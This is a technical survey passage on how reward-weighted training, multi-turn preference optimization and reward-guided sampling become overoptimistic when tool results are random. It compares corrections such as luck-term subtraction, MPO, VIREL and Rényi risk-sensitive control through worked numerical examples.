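Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of answers without first fitting a reward model. It assumes that people prefer answer x to answer y with probability σ(r(x) − r(y)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z). For single answers, the KL-regularized optimum satisfies r(x) = β log(π(x)/π0(x)) + β log Z. Both answers respond to the same prompt, so β log Z cancels in r(x) − r(y), and DPO can adjust π until its log-ratios predict people's choices.

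To apply this to an agent, one would like to replace the single log-ratio with a sum over the agent's messages. Rearranging the previous section's breakdown of a run's reward under the fixed-dynamics optimum gives that sum:

β Σ log(π(a_h | s_h)/π0(a_h | s_h)) = r(τ) − V(s_1) − Σ (V(s_{h+1}) − E[V(s_{h+1})])

Two runs from the same prompt have the same starting value V(s_1), so it cancels when we compare them. The last sum is the luck term, which generally differs between the runs. It vanishes only if every tool result is deterministic or has no effect on value.

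Xiong and colleagues omit the luck term from their multi-turn DPO loss, which is valid for their mathematics agents because the interpreter's results are deterministic. *Building Coding Agents via Entropy-Enhanced Multi-Turn Preference Optimization* (2025) assumes deterministic results for software engineering too. That assumption is reasonable for a test suite that always returns the same result for the same code, but not for flaky tests or downloads that sometimes time out.

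*Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents* (Shi, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) introduces DMPO, which penalizes changes in how often the agent visits each combination of state and action. Shi and colleagues derive an optimum that multiplies each combination's base frequency by exp(r/β), and the tools' probabilities cancel in the resulting loss. But the agent may be unable to reach this optimum, since it cannot make a call's successful results more common relative to its failed ones. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that possibility and call their loss a good approximation.

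### Is the preference error optimistic or only noisy?

Although the luck term averages zero over real runs, omitting it can cause an error that remains even with unlimited data, because the preference model passes each reward difference through the curve σ before the loss averages over runs.

Suppose an agent can use either a fast database tool or a safe one. With probability 0.6, the fast run scores 2 points more than the safe run, and people then prefer it with probability σ(2) = 0.88. Otherwise it scores 11 points less, and people almost never prefer it. The fast run therefore wins 0.6 × 0.88, or 53%, of comparisons. DPO without the luck term fits this win rate, so at β = 1 the agent picks the fast tool 53% of the time, compared with 4% under the fixed-dynamics optimum. DMPO gives the same result here because the agent makes only one choice.

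The error is optimistic in this case because people can't prefer the safe run more than 100% of the time, however much damage the fast tool does. A smaller β makes the error larger. At β = 0.1, the agent picks the fast tool 76% of the time. If people always chose the higher-scoring run, the fast tool would win 60% of comparisons and the agent would pick it 98% of the time.

The error can also be pessimistic. Suppose an agent can choose between a sure reward of 1 and a gamble that gives 100 with 10% probability and 0 otherwise. The gamble averages 10, so the fixed-dynamics optimum at β = 1 takes it 99.99% of the time. But the gamble wins only 34% of comparisons, so DPO without the luck term takes it 34% of the time. The loss depends mostly on how often an action wins and too little on how much it wins or loses by.

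When all the reward differences are small, σ is nearly linear, so the average preference reflects the average reward and the luck term acts mostly as noise. The error therefore depends on both β and how large the reward differences are on the preference model's scale.

Xiong and colleagues suggest training a network to estimate V, using it to estimate the luck in each run, and including that estimate in the loss. They leave this correction to future work. In the database example, the luck term is 5.2 for a successful fast call and −7.8 for a failed one. Subtracting these from the reward differences of 2 and −11 gives −3.2 in both cases. That is the difference between the tools' average rewards, so the corrected loss recovers the right policy.

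Another solution is to fit a reward model to the completed runs and then use policy gradients. The reward model can learn that a successful fast run should score 2 points higher than a safe one, and a failed fast run 11 points lower. Policy gradients then average those scores over real tool results. DPO and reward modeling followed by reinforcement learning have the same ideal optimum for single answers, but their optima differ when tool results are random. Shani and colleagues develop a multi-turn version of the second approach and prove that it converges to the optimal policy for the learned reward.

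Judging actions instead of outcomes also avoids the luck term. Verma recommends building preference pairs from individual steps of a web agent's runs. A checker takes two actions from the same page, such as setting a ticket's priority to "High" or "Low", and compares them with the user's goal. Verma argues that a failed run usually contains many correct steps, and reports that pairing whole runs lowers the success rate by about 6.5%. With step-level pairs, a later server failure also doesn't count against a correct action, as long as the checker ignores the run's outcome.

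### When a language model simulates the tool

Real tools can be slow, expensive or dangerous to train on, so developers sometimes use a language model to simulate them. Liu and colleagues cite ZeroSearch, which simulates a search engine and controls the quality of the results. Whether such training introduces optimism depends on whether the agent's reward can change the simulator.

If the simulator is a separate model with frozen weights, training the agent cannot change it, so policy gradients find the fixed-dynamics optimum for the simulated tool. The agent can still become overconfident if the simulated tool succeeds more often than the real one. For example, if the simulated fast tool works 95% of the time instead of 60%, its average reward in training is 2.35, and the agent learns to pick it 79% of the time, close to the posterior's 82%. This is a modelling error, which developers can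 correct by matching the simulator to logs of the real tool.

The bias appears in full if one model writes both the agent's messages and the tool's results, and the reward and KL penalty apply to all of its tokens. The model then controls all the text in the run, as a model with no tools does, so training can reach the trajectory posterior. In the database example, the model would learn to simulate a fast tool that succeeds nearly every time. The average reward in training would be 2.63, but the same agent would average −1.61 with the real tools.

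Masking the simulated results removes the direct reward for lucky ones. But if the agent and simulator share weights, updates to the agent can also change the simulator, so a frozen copy of the simulator is safer. Fine-tuning on only the successful simulated runs brings the bias back even with a frozen simulator, for the same reason as with real tools.

Rewarding a simulator does not always make it optimistic. *Co-Evolving Acting and Forecasting for Language Agents* (2026) describes RWML, which trains a model to predict the next state before it learns to act. The reward depends on how well the prediction matches the recorded state, so it encourages accuracy whether or not the task succeeded.

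The table applies each method to the database example at β = 1, assuming unlimited data and a network that can represent the optimum.

| Training method | Chance of picking the fast tool | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Policy gradient on real runs | 4% | Avoids the bias, but dividing by the group's standard deviation can hide rare, severe losses |
| Fine-tuning on runs weighted by exp(R/β) | 82% | Has the bias, with or without masking |
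| The same, repeated for three rounds | 99% | The bias grows |
| Fine-tuning once on runs with positive reward | 38% | Ignores the size of losses, and a stricter filter favors luck |
| Multi-turn DPO or DMPO without the luck term | 53% | Has a systematic error that can be optimistic or pessimistic |
| Multi-turn DPO with the exact luck term | 4% | Avoids the bias |
| Reward model for whole runs, then policy gradient | 4% | Avoids the bias |
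| Policy gradient with an accurate, frozen simulator | 4% | Avoids the bias |
| KL-regularized training of the agent and simulator together | 82% | Has the bias in full |

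## What happens when reward guides sampling at run time?

Reward-guided sampling avoids optimism bias when an agent can try several runs in copies of its environment and keep one that succeeded. The bias appears when the agent must commit to a call before seeing the result, and that call is scored as if the agent could choose a lucky result. These methods leave the model's weights unchanged and use reward to select among its outputs. Researchers developed most of them for plain text, where nothing outside the model is random.

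### Steering a model while it writes

In best-of-N, the base model writes N answers, a scorer rates each one, and the user gets the answer with the highest reward. If each answer passes a test with probability p, at least one of N passes with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N, so a 10% pass rate becomes 79% at N = 15. The method stays fairly close to the base model. *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (Mudgal, Lee and colleagues, 2023) uses an upper limit of log N − (N − 1)/N on the KL divergence, which is 1.77 at N = 15. Best-of-N scores only finished answers, using the reward each one earned, so it uses neither the mean of future rewards nor their log-mean-exp.

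Best-of-N has to finish every draft before it can reject any. Mudgal and colleagues' controlled decoding instead steers the model token by token. A second network, the prefix scorer, estimates the average reward the base model would get if it continued from the text so far plus a candidate token. The method then multiplies each candidate's base probability by exp(score/β) and samples the next token from the rescaled probabilities.

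This mean is the right score for Mudgal and colleagues' objective, which changes one token and lets the base model write the rest. It is too low when the scorer will steer the later tokens too, as the left-or-right example showed. They acknowledge that their token-by-token objective is more restrictive than the usual one for whole answers. They also test a compromise between token-by-token scoring and best-of-N. It drafts several short blocks of text, keeps the one with the best score, and repeats. This method matched the reward of best-of-N with up to ten times fewer drafts.

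Q♯, the method of Zhou and colleagues, uses the log-mean-exp, which they prove is exact for text. Its network predicts the whole distribution of rewards the base model might get from a given point, so one network works for any β. In their experiments, a network with 1 billion parameters guided models with 8 billion. On grade-school mathematics, Llama 3 solved 69.1% of problems alone, 77.8% with controlled decoding and 78.4% with Q♯. The two methods were close in accuracy, but controlled decoding moved the model much further from its base, with a KL divergence of 6.39 against 2.65 for Q♯. On competition problems, Llama 3.1 solved 43.9% alone, 45.3% with controlled decoding and 46.7% with Q♯, with divergences of 26.8 for controlled decoding and 8.69 for Q♯.

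### Copying promising drafts

Sequential Monte Carlo keeps several drafts going at once and moves computation toward the promising ones. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, describe a version for text with learned lookahead functions, which they call twists. In the simplest form, each step has three parts:

1. The base model adds a token to each of K drafts.
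2. Each draft gets a weight equal to its new twist value divided by its previous one.
3. The algorithm draws K drafts from the current set, with replacement, in proportion to these weights. It may copy a good draft several times and drop a bad one.

At the last token, the method replaces the twist with the true exp(r/β), so an inaccurate twist wastes drafts but does not change the distribution the method approaches as K grows.

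The best twist for a partial answer is the average of exp(r/β) over the base model's completions, so Zhao and colleagues score by log-mean-exp, as Zhou and colleagues do. A twist can also steer token choice directly, by multiplying each token's base probability by the twist value of the text with that token added.

*Reject, Resample, Repeat* (Golowich, Chen and colleagues, 2026) scores partial answers by their mean reward under the base model. This score is also exact, because the target is the base probability times the reward itself, without an exponential. With a pass/fail reward, the target is the base model conditioned on passing, and the mean reward is the probability of passing. The important difference between methods is whether they average before or after applying the function that turns rewards into weights. Controlled decoding averages first and then exponentiates, whereas exact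 sampling for text applies the function first.

Golowich and colleagues prove that the sampling error shrinks at least as fast as one over the square root of the number of drafts, if the scorer is reasonably accurate and the target never raises one step's probability too much. Their theorem covers any chain of random steps, so it would also apply to runs with random tool results. In those runs, it would guarantee that the sampled distribution is close to the trajectory posterior, which is the wrong target for an agent that acts only once.

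Closeness to the target also did not predict accuracy in their mathematics experiments. Sequential Monte Carlo with 32 drafts beat best-of-32 on most problems in a standard set of 500, but scorers further from the ideal often gave higher accuracy. Golowich and colleagues leave the reason open.

### A mean over tool results

For text, the log-mean-exp is exact because the model can produce the good ending itself, but an agent that has sent a search query cannot make the page load. The correct recursion for a single live run is therefore the mixed one behind the fixed-dynamics optimum, which takes a log-mean-exp over the agent's own messages and a plain mean over tool results. This recursion can score partial runs as well as guide training.

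Suppose an agent needs a figure that appears on a live web page and in an archive. The live page loads half the time, and when it does, the base model reads the figure correctly 60% of the time. If the page does not load, the task fails. The archive always loads, but its layout is confusing, so the base model reads the figure correctly only 20% of the time. A correct figure earns a reward of 1, β is 0.2, and the base model chooses each source half the time.

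The calculation works backward from the final message, whose score is its reward because no tool result follows it. Guidance multiplies the odds of a correct reading by e^5, or 148, so the agent reads the live page correctly 99.6% of the time and the archive 97.4% of the time. The soft value is 0.90 if the live page loads, 0 if it fails to load, and 0.68 for the archive. The mixed recursion therefore gives the live query a value of 0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.45.

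| Scoring rule for the first call | Live page | Archive | Chance of choosing the live page | Chance of success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean over messages and tool results | 0.30 | 0.20 | 62% | 68% |
| Log-mean-exp over both | 0.76 | 0.68 | 60% | 69% |
| Log-mean-exp over messages, mean over tool results | 0.45 | 0.68 | 24% | 86% |

The first two rules make similar choices for different reasons. The plain mean undervalues the archive because it leaves out the improvement that guidance will bring to the agent's reading. The log-mean-exp includes that improvement, but it also values the live query as if guidance could make the page load.

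A network that predicts only the distribution of the base model's final rewards cannot fix this. It would give the live page a 30% chance of success and the archive 20%, without distinguishing failures to load from misreadings. Developers could instead train one scorer on states where a tool result has just arrived and a second on proposed calls. For each call, the second would learn to predict the average score the first gives to the results returned.

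### Agentic Monte Carlo

Hwang and colleagues apply sequential Monte Carlo to whole agent runs. Their method, Agentic Monte Carlo, is for models that developers can reach only through an API, so it needs neither the model's weights nor its token probabilities. The agent starts N runs of the same task in parallel. At one or two chosen steps, a smaller value network reads each run's history and estimates the reward still to come. The algorithm then resamples the runs, copying promising ones and dropping others, and the agent continues from the resampled set. At the end, the method keeps the run with the highest reward.

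They present this as a way to simulate reinforcement learning. Their proof represents a run as a chain of states, with the environment's transition probabilities folded into the policy, and shows that the optimum of KL-regularized training equals the trajectory posterior. As with DRIFT, the equality holds only if training can produce any distribution over runs, so it fails when random tool results affect the value of a run.

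Hwang and colleagues want their method to cover that case. They contrast it with an earlier method for deterministic dynamics, and describe tool interactions as opaque and "possibly stochastic". In the earlier database example, where the fast tool earns 3 with probability 0.6 and −10 otherwise, a trained agent would pick the fast tool 4% of the time, while exact posterior sampling would return runs that used it 82% of the time. The sampler could therefore approximate the trajectory posterior correctly and still choose differently from a trained agent.

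The method Hwang and colleagues tested also differs from exact posterior sampling. In theory, the value network should predict the log-mean-exp of future reward. Estimating this properly requires several continuations from each state, but they use only one. The log of a single exponentiated reward is just that reward, so they train the network to predict realized reward by squared error. The network therefore estimates the mean reward, which they accept is no longer the soft value.

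But for each training task, they generated three runs (eight for one environment) and kept only the one with the highest reward as training data. If a task succeeds 30% of the time, the best of three runs succeeds 66% of the time and the best of eight 94%. The log-mean-exp at β = 1, the value they use in training, would be only 0.42. A value network trained on the selected runs could therefore be more optimistic about that task than the theory requires. They also list the loss as "exponentially weighted" in their settings, which could move the estimate further from a plain mean if the weights depend on reward.

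The single-run target was also compared with one closer to the log-mean-exp, using three runs per task. On one benchmark, the single-run target scored 0.347 and the other 0.332, so the more faithful target brought no visible gain.

### Scores on three simulated environments

The main experiments use WebShop (a simulated online store), SciWorld (a text simulator of elementary science experiments), and TextCraft (a crafting game based on Minecraft). Each method gets 15 runs per task, except the baseline, which gets one. The table gives average scores for agents with a standard prompt that asks for a thought before each action.

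| Environment and agent | One run | Best-of-15 | Agentic Monte Carlo |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WebShop, Llama-3.2-11B | 0.159 | 0.562 | 0.625 |
| WebShop, GPT-4.1-mini | 0.113 | 0.403 | 0.488 |
| WebShop, GPT-5.1 | 0.171 | 0.519 | 0.543 |
| SciWorld, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.013 | 0.311 | 0.347 |
| SciWorld, GPT-4.1-mini | 0.250 | 0.616 | 0.673 |
| SciWorld, GPT-5.1 | 0.090 | 0.533 | 0.597 |
| TextCraft, Llama-3.2-11B | 0.102 | 0.296 | 0.543 |
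| TextCraft, GPT-4.1-mini | 0.432 | 0.728 | 0.852 |
| TextCraft, GPT-5.1 | 0.691 | 0.889 | 0.790 |

Resampling helped in eight of the nine rows. Still, in every row except Llama on TextCraft, going from one run to 15 improved results more than adding the value network did. Both multi-run methods also pick the final run using the environment's true reward, which a deployed agent may not have.

Best-of-15 won with GPT-5.1 on TextCraft. Hwang and colleagues suggest that the agent's runs were already good and too similar for the value network to distinguish, so resampling dropped some that would have succeeded. Resampling can drop successful runs even with a perfect value network. Suppose one of two runs is certain to succeed and the other is certain to fail. At β = 1, resampling drops the successful run 7% of the time, while best-of-2 always keeps it. The paper's proof that resampling improves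 results covers the average reward of the runs, not the highest.

The paper also compares Agentic Monte Carlo with GRPO on SciWorld. The GRPO baseline was retrained after a leak of 30% of the test tasks was removed from an existing codebase. With the same 3-billion-parameter base model, GRPO scored 0.185 as best-of-5 and 0.187 as best-of-20, while Agentic Monte Carlo scored 0.133 with five runs and 0.216 with 20. The 20-run version cost about $148 to train and $211 to run on the test set, while GRPO cost $395 to train and $50 to run. With GPT-5.1 as the agent and only five runs, Agentic Monte Carlo reached 0.518, but most of that advantage probably comes from the stronger model.

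These scores do not test whether training and posterior sampling have the same optimum, because the two methods find different approximations and the final step of Agentic Monte Carlo picks the best run instead of drawing one from the posterior. The environments also seem to contain little of the randomness that would separate the two optima. In TextCraft, fixed recipes determine what the agent can craft. WebShop scores a purchase by how well the product's attributes match the request. SciWorld rewards completing the required stages of an experiment, though a simulator of that size could include some random events. Hwang and colleagues did not measure how often the same action gives different results, and they attribute the variation between trials to the model's sampling.

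Two further tests used a weather service and a film database, where the agent mostly looks up recorded facts. Agentic Monte Carlo usually matched or beat best-of-N on these tests, but with Llama and five runs on the film tasks, it scored 0.783 and best-of-N scored 0.833.

A simple check would be to replay each recorded sequence of actions from the same starting state and count how often the results change. If they never change, the posterior and the fixed-dynamics optimum agree. A successful run then works again when repeated, even if the agent could not have predicted the results the first time. For example, a search that found the right product in one copy of WebShop will find it again if the catalogue has not changed.

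### Keeping a lucky run and repeating it

When tools have random outcomes, the benefit of selection depends on what happens to the chosen run. Suppose the agent in the database example makes 15 runs, each in its own copy of the database, and the base model picks each tool half the time. At least one fast call succeeds in 99.5% of such batches. If the agent can put the successful copy into service and delete the others, it keeps the lucky result that selection favored, and its average reward is 2.99.

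If the agent can only copy the winning actions, it must call the fast tool again on the live database. That call still fails 40% of the time, and the average reward falls to −2.18. A coding agent can often keep the files from its best run, but a simulated purchase or email has no effect outside the simulator, so the agent would have to repeat the action.

The same distinction affects how to score unfinished runs. If the agent can keep drawing tool results in fresh copies until the end, some optimism about future results is justified. A call that works 10% of the time has a 79% chance of working at least once in 15 independent copies, so it would be a mistake to prune it in favor of a sure reward of 0.5. If the rest of the run must happen once on a live system, the call is worth only its average reward, and the mixed recursion gives the right score.

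*NeSyFS* (Xu and Fekri, 2026) applies similar resampling to simulated futures. Its agent normally acts step by step, but starts planning after a separate check has repeatedly rejected its proposed actions. A language model then simulates several futures, predicting the agent's actions and the environment's responses. After each simulated step, the model evaluates whether the agent has made progress, and resampling favors the futures where it has. The agent then picks one surviving future at random and takes that future's first action in the real environment.

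Here the bias can affect the agent's choice, because resampling happens after the model has simulated the result. Suppose the model predicts the fast tool's success rate perfectly and the planner looks one step ahead. Resampling then has the same effect as selecting runs for fine-tuning. The agent chooses the fast tool 38% of the time if resampling keeps only futures with progress, and 82% of the time if it weights futures by exp(reward/β) at β = 1. If the model always simulated the most likely result, the fast tool would never fail in a plan.

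The agent could avoid this by simulating many results for each proposed call and averaging their values before comparing calls. Acting on only the first step also limits the damage, because the agent can base later choices on what actually happened.

Xu and Fekri report that, with GPT-5, their system succeeded on 63.3% of WebShop tasks and 69.4% of ScienceWorld (SciWorld) tasks, compared with 38.7% and 35.5% for a standard agent. But the system also adds a structured memory and a check on each action, so these results do not show how much the planner contributed. Hwang and colleagues also used both environments, and luck probably plays little part in either.

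Real runs cause a different problem when the agent cannot undo the ones it discards. If the 15 database runs all act on live records, three of them damage a record on average. The agent can still report the best run, with a reward of 3, but the total reward over all 15 runs averages −9. To judge such a method fairly, developers would have to count the effects of every run, including those the agent discarded.

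## Can the inference problem be changed so that it no longer assumes luck?

Yes, and for a tool-using language model, the most practical change is to average over possible tool results before exponentiating. Researchers in control and robotics have found several other changes, most of which lead to either the fixed-dynamics optimum or plain reward maximization. The difficulty is usually estimating the averages these methods need.

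The earlier database example provides a test for each change. In that example, the fast tool earns 3 or −10 and the safe tool always earns 1. At β = 1, a correction should lower the chance of picking the fast tool from 82% under the trajectory posterior toward 4% under the fixed-dynamics optimum.

### Weighting actions by their average return

Abdolmaleki, Springenberg and colleagues (2018), in *Maximum a Posteriori Policy Optimisation*, start from the same exponentiated evidence as control as inference, but they consider only distributions that keep the true dynamics. Their algorithm, MPO, alternates two steps. First, a network called a critic estimates Q(s, a), the average return from taking action a in state s and then following the current policy π. Each action gets a new probability:

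q(a | s) ∝ π(a | s) exp(Q(s, a)/η)

where the temperature η has the role of β. Then the policy network learns to imitate q by ordinary supervised training.

Earlier methods of this kind typically weighted each run by the return it happened to get. Reward-weighted fine-tuning does this too, which is why it learns to pick the fast tool 82% of the time. MPO instead bases each weight on the critic's value for the call, which fixes the problem without changing the data or the loss. Of 1,000 runs by the base model, 500 call the fast tool. The critic assigns each of these calls a value of −2.2, so each run gets a weight of e^−2.2 = 0.11, whether it succeeded or failed. These runs have a combined weight of 55, compared with 1,359 for the 500 safe runs. A model that imitates the weighted data therefore picks the fast tool 4% of the time.

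The critic has to score a call before its result arrives. If it scored the history afterwards, it would return 3 or −10, and the weights would again favor lucky calls. Averaging over too few results leaves some of the bias. If a developer ran each call five times and exponentiated the mean reward, the trained model would still pick the fast tool 42% of the time. With 20 repeats the figure is 10%, and with 100 it is 5%. A critic network can pool results from many similar calls, so it may need fewer repeats of each. Abdolmaleki and colleagues train their critic by squared error, which is smallest when the prediction equals the average.

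*V-MPO (2019)* is a variant that weights actions by advantage, which is how much better an action is than the policy's average in that state. The advantage also has to be an average over results, because subtracting the same baseline from every run's return before exponentiating doesn't change the relative weights. Single-run advantages would again give 82%.

In MPO, the developer sets a limit on the KL divergence between q and π, and the algorithm finds the temperature η that meets it. With a limit of 0.1, η is about 3.4 in the database example, and one round lowers the chance of picking the fast tool from 50% to 28%. A different limit would change the speed of learning, but the safe tool would become more likely under any limit.

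MPO differs from KL-regularized training toward a fixed base model because each round starts from the latest policy, so repeated rounds can move far from the original. Murphy describes KL control as the version that holds the prior fixed. MPO's critic also calculates values as if later actions will come from the current policy. In the earlier choice between a coin-flip service and a service with one correct request format, it therefore rates both at 0.5 in the first round. By the second round the agent has learned the format, and at η = 0.2 it picks the better service 92% of the time.

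In the experiments, MPO learned from little data. On 18 simulated control tasks, it needed fewer than 1,000 runs on average to reach its best performance, and PPO sometimes took ten times as long. On an obstacle course for a two-legged walker, MPO needed about 70,000 runs to match what PPO learned in about a million. But the physics simulator used for these tasks is deterministic given the state and action, so the results provide little evidence about optimism.

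To use this method, a language-model agent would sample several possible calls from the same history and have a critic score each one. The agent would not need to run them all, since the critic can compare calls that nobody has tried from that history. The critic would have to be accurate, though, because exponentiation also magnifies its errors.

### Is the direction of the divergence to blame?

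*VIREL* (Fellows, Mahajan and colleagues, 2018) instead attributes risk-seeking to the direction of the KL divergence. Imitating weighted runs minimizes KL(target‖policy), while reinforcement learning minimizes KL(policy‖target). *VIREL* argues that imitation encourages risky policies by reducing the influence of large negative rewards, and includes MPO in this criticism.

They also state that both directions of the divergence give the same optimal policy if the policy class can represent it, training finds the global optimum, and the agent can observe the full state. The database example meets all three conditions, yet one direction gives 82% and the other 4%, because no policy can match the target's lucky tool results. MPO's imitation step is harmless in the same example because its target already uses average returns. The direction matters when the target is a distribution over whole runs,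 but much less once luck has been averaged out of the target for each action.

VIREL uses the KL(policy‖target) direction and a critic of expected return. Its target policy is proportional to exp(Q(s, a)/ε), where the temperature ε measures how far the critic is from satisfying the ordinary Bellman equation, which averages over outcomes. The agent therefore explores while its critic is inaccurate and settles on the best action as the critic improves. In the database example, it would eventually always choose the safe tool.

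ε is hard to estimate when a tool's results are random. The reward of a fast call has a variance of about 41, so even a perfect critic would have a mean squared error of about 41 when compared with single results. An agent that used this error as its temperature would keep choosing almost at random. Separating the critic's error from the tool's randomness generally takes at least two independent results from the same state, which an agent can get only if it can copy its environment.

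Fellows and colleagues also object to fixed temperatures. In their example, one action earns a reward of 1 and another leads to k worthless options. An entropy bonus rewards having many options, so at temperature 1 and without discounting, the agent prefers the worthless branch once k reaches 3. A KL penalty avoids this, because having many options does not in itself move the policy away from the base model. With an even prior over the two actions, the KL-regularized policy picks the rewarding one 73% of the time for any k.

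VIREL's algorithms performed about as well as soft actor-critic, a standard entropy-regularized method, on simple simulated robots and clearly better on complex ones such as a humanoid. These experiments did not measure risk-seeking either.

### Making the evidence linear in reward

Another solution is to drop the exponential. If every reward lies between 0 and 1, the reward itself can be treated as the probability of success. Averaging then causes no distortion, because the average probability of success equals the average reward.

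*Using Expectation-Maximization for Reinforcement Learning* (Dayan and Hinton, 1997) uses this approach to analyze a procedure Hinton proposed in 1989. It shows when the procedure is guaranteed to raise the mean return, even if the policy's parameters change a lot. The proof relates the procedure to expectation–maximization, an algorithm that alternates between inferring hidden variables and refitting a model.

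Toussaint and Storkey (2006), in *Probabilistic Inference for Solving Discrete and Continuous State Markov Decision Processes*, extended the idea to long tasks with rewards at many steps. They imagine that the task stops at a random time T, with probability (1 − γ)γ^T, and that only the reward at that moment counts. The probability of success is then

P(success) = Σ (1 − γ) γ^T E[r_T] = (1 − γ) E[Σ γ^T r_T]

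The last expectation is the ordinary discounted return, so maximizing the probability of success is the same as maximizing average return. The posterior probability of an action is proportional to π(a | s) Q(s, a), with no exponential.

In the database example, adding 10 to each reward and dividing by 13 gives a failure a reward of 0, a fast success 1 and the safe tool 0.85. The fast tool's average is 0.6, so the probability of choosing it falls to 41% after one round and 3% after ten. The posterior still falsely implies that the fast tool always succeeds, because failures have zero weight. But the agent correctly shifts toward the safe tool, because the total weight of the fast calls reflects how often they work.

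Toussaint and Storkey tested the method on a maze of 100 by 100 squares in which actions had random effects 20% of the time. In the parts of the maze the agent was likely to visit, the method found the same policy as two standard planning algorithms. Their version picks the best action in each round, so it is effectively equivalent to policy iteration, one of those two algorithms. *Probabilistic inference for solving (PO)MDPs* (Toussaint, Harmeling and Storkey, 2006) applied the approach to problems where the agent cannot see the full state, as is usual for an agent calling outside services.

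For a pass/fail reward, using linear evidence amounts to imitating only the successful runs, which some developers already do. It works poorly when losses are rare and huge. The earlier cleanup script earns 1 except for a one-in-a-thousand loss of 10,000, while a careful check always earns 0.9. After rescaling, they average 0.99900 and 0.99999, so proportional updates would favor the check but would take about 2,200 rounds to reduce the script's probability from 50% to 10%. The method also has no KL penalty, so a developer who wants the model to stay close to its base would have to add one.

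### Removing luck from the weights

Arriojas, Adamczyk and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Inference Approach for Entropy Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Dynamics*, leave the inference procedure alone and change the problem they give it. They make the prior dynamics pessimistic by exactly the amount that conditioning will make them optimistic. With V as the soft value under the true dynamics, the altered dynamics and rewards are

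p_b(s' | s, a) = p(s' | s, a) exp(−V(s')/β) / C, where C = E[exp(−V(s')/β)]

r_b(s, a) = r(s, a) + β KL(p‖p_b)

Conditioning on success multiplies p_b by exp(V(s')/β), which cancels the pessimistic factor and restores the true dynamics. The optimistic backup also becomes correct, because its log-mean-exp over next states is now −β log C and the added reward is E[V(s')] + β log C. These sum to E[V(s')], the plain average that the fixed-dynamics optimum uses.

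In the database example, the altered prior gives the fast tool about a 3-in-a-million chance of working and adds 6.88 to the reward for calling it. Inference with these changes correctly gives the tool a 60% chance of working and a value of −2.2.

A language-model developer cannot change how a real tool behaves, but could get the same effect by reweighting real runs. Multiplying the two alterations together along a run makes C cancel, and the weight of a run with total reward R becomes

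exp((R − Σ (V(s') − E[V(s')]))/β)

The sum is the luck term that multi-turn preference training often leaves out. Subtracting it gives successful and failed fast calls the same weight, e^−2.2. If V is exact, the base model's reweighted runs have the same distribution as runs from the fixed-dynamics optimum with real tools. Subtracting the term would fix both reward-weighted fine-tuning and methods that resample runs, such as Agentic Monte Carlo.

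The changes to the dynamics and rewards depend on V, which is itself part of the solution. Arriojas and colleagues therefore start with the unaltered problem, solve it by ordinary inference, use the resulting values to alter the dynamics and rewards, and repeat until the posterior dynamics match the real ones. They tested this on small grid worlds. In one, wind near a cliff pushes the agent left 35% of the time and down 35% of the time, and the penalty for falling is five times that for an ordinary step. The uncorrected agent failed to predict how often it would fall. Over successive rounds, the optimism disappeared and the agent reached the optimal policy. A version that learned from recorded experience, without knowing the wind's probabilities, also worked.

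Arriojas and colleagues have not proved that the procedure always converges, and they leave neural networks to future work. An agent with long text histories would need a network to estimate V before and after each tool result, and errors in those estimates would leave some luck in the weights.

### A dial for risk

Ito and Kashima (2024), in *Risk-Sensitive Control as Inference with Rényi Divergence*, keep the trajectory posterior q as the target but change how they measure distance from it. The Rényi divergence generalizes the KL divergence with an extra parameter, written here as ρ:

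D(p_π‖q) = (1/ρ) log E_π[(p_π(τ)/q(τ))^ρ]

It approaches the KL divergence as ρ approaches zero. The dynamics cancel in the ratio, as they did for the KL divergence, but the average is still over what really happens. With a base policy in place of their uniform prior, minimizing this divergence leads to the backup

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) − (β/ρ) log E[exp(−ρ V(s')/β)]

As ρ approaches −1, this becomes the optimistic backup. Near zero, it becomes the plain average, and above zero, it gives extra weight to bad outcomes. The table shows the effect on the database example at β = 1.

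| ρ | Value of the fast tool | Chance of picking it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| −1 (trajectory posterior) | 2.49 | 82% |
| −0.5 | 1.98 | 73% |
| −0.1 | −0.44 | 19% |
| 0 (fixed-dynamics optimum) | −2.20 | 4% |
| 0.1 | −4.26 | 0.5% |
| 1 | −9.08 | 0.004% |

Ito and Kashima also prove that ρ makes no difference when the dynamics are deterministic, even though the policy is random. A model that only writes text therefore has the same optimum for every value of ρ.

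A risk-sensitive form of soft actor-critic was trained on a simulated pendulum of length 1, then tested at lengths 1.25 and 1.5 without retraining. Policies with larger ρ lost less performance. At ρ = 0.02 the distribution of costs hardly changed, while ordinary soft actor-critic developed a cluster of high-cost runs at length 1.5. The test was small, with one selected policy per setting, and it measured robustness to a changed environment rather than to bad luck in a familiar one.

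Learning failed when |ρ| exceeded 0.03, because the exponentials became numerically unstable. The usable range depends on the scale of the rewards. For a language-model agent with a possible loss of 1,000, setting β = 1 and ρ = 1 would require computing e^1000, which is too large for standard computer arithmetic. Rare losses also dominate the average, so the agent would need many runs to estimate it. A small positive ρ might still be useful for agents that can delete data or send money.

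*Equivalence Between Continuous-Time Risk-Sensitive Control and Rényi Divergence Minimization* extends the result to systems that change continuously. It assumes that the controls and the noise act through the same channels, so that a motor, for example, could reproduce any push from the wind. A language model has no such control over whether a web page loads.

### Planning as its own type of inference

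*What type of inference is planning?* argues that people have used "planning as inference" to mean several different calculations. Suppose a download arrives in format A, B or C, with probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. One program opens only A, and the other opens both B and C. The agent sees the format before choosing a program.

| Type of inference | What it looks for | Calculated chance of success |
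| --- | --- | --- |
| Maximum a posteriori (MAP) | The single most probable successful run: format A and its program | 0.4 |
| Marginal MAP | The best action fixed in advance: the program for B and C | 0.6 |
| Marginal, with an even prior over programs | All successful runs together | 0.5 |
| Planning | The best rule for responding to the format | 1.0 |

MAP does not account for B and C together being more common than A. Marginal MAP adds up the outcomes correctly, but its choice cannot depend on them. Marginal inference, which produces the trajectory posterior, does select the right program after the format is seen, but it calculates the chance of success as if the base model would choose at random.

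The paper shows that each type maximizes the same expression with a different entropy term. For planning, the quantity is

(1/λ) max over π of log E_π[exp(λR)]

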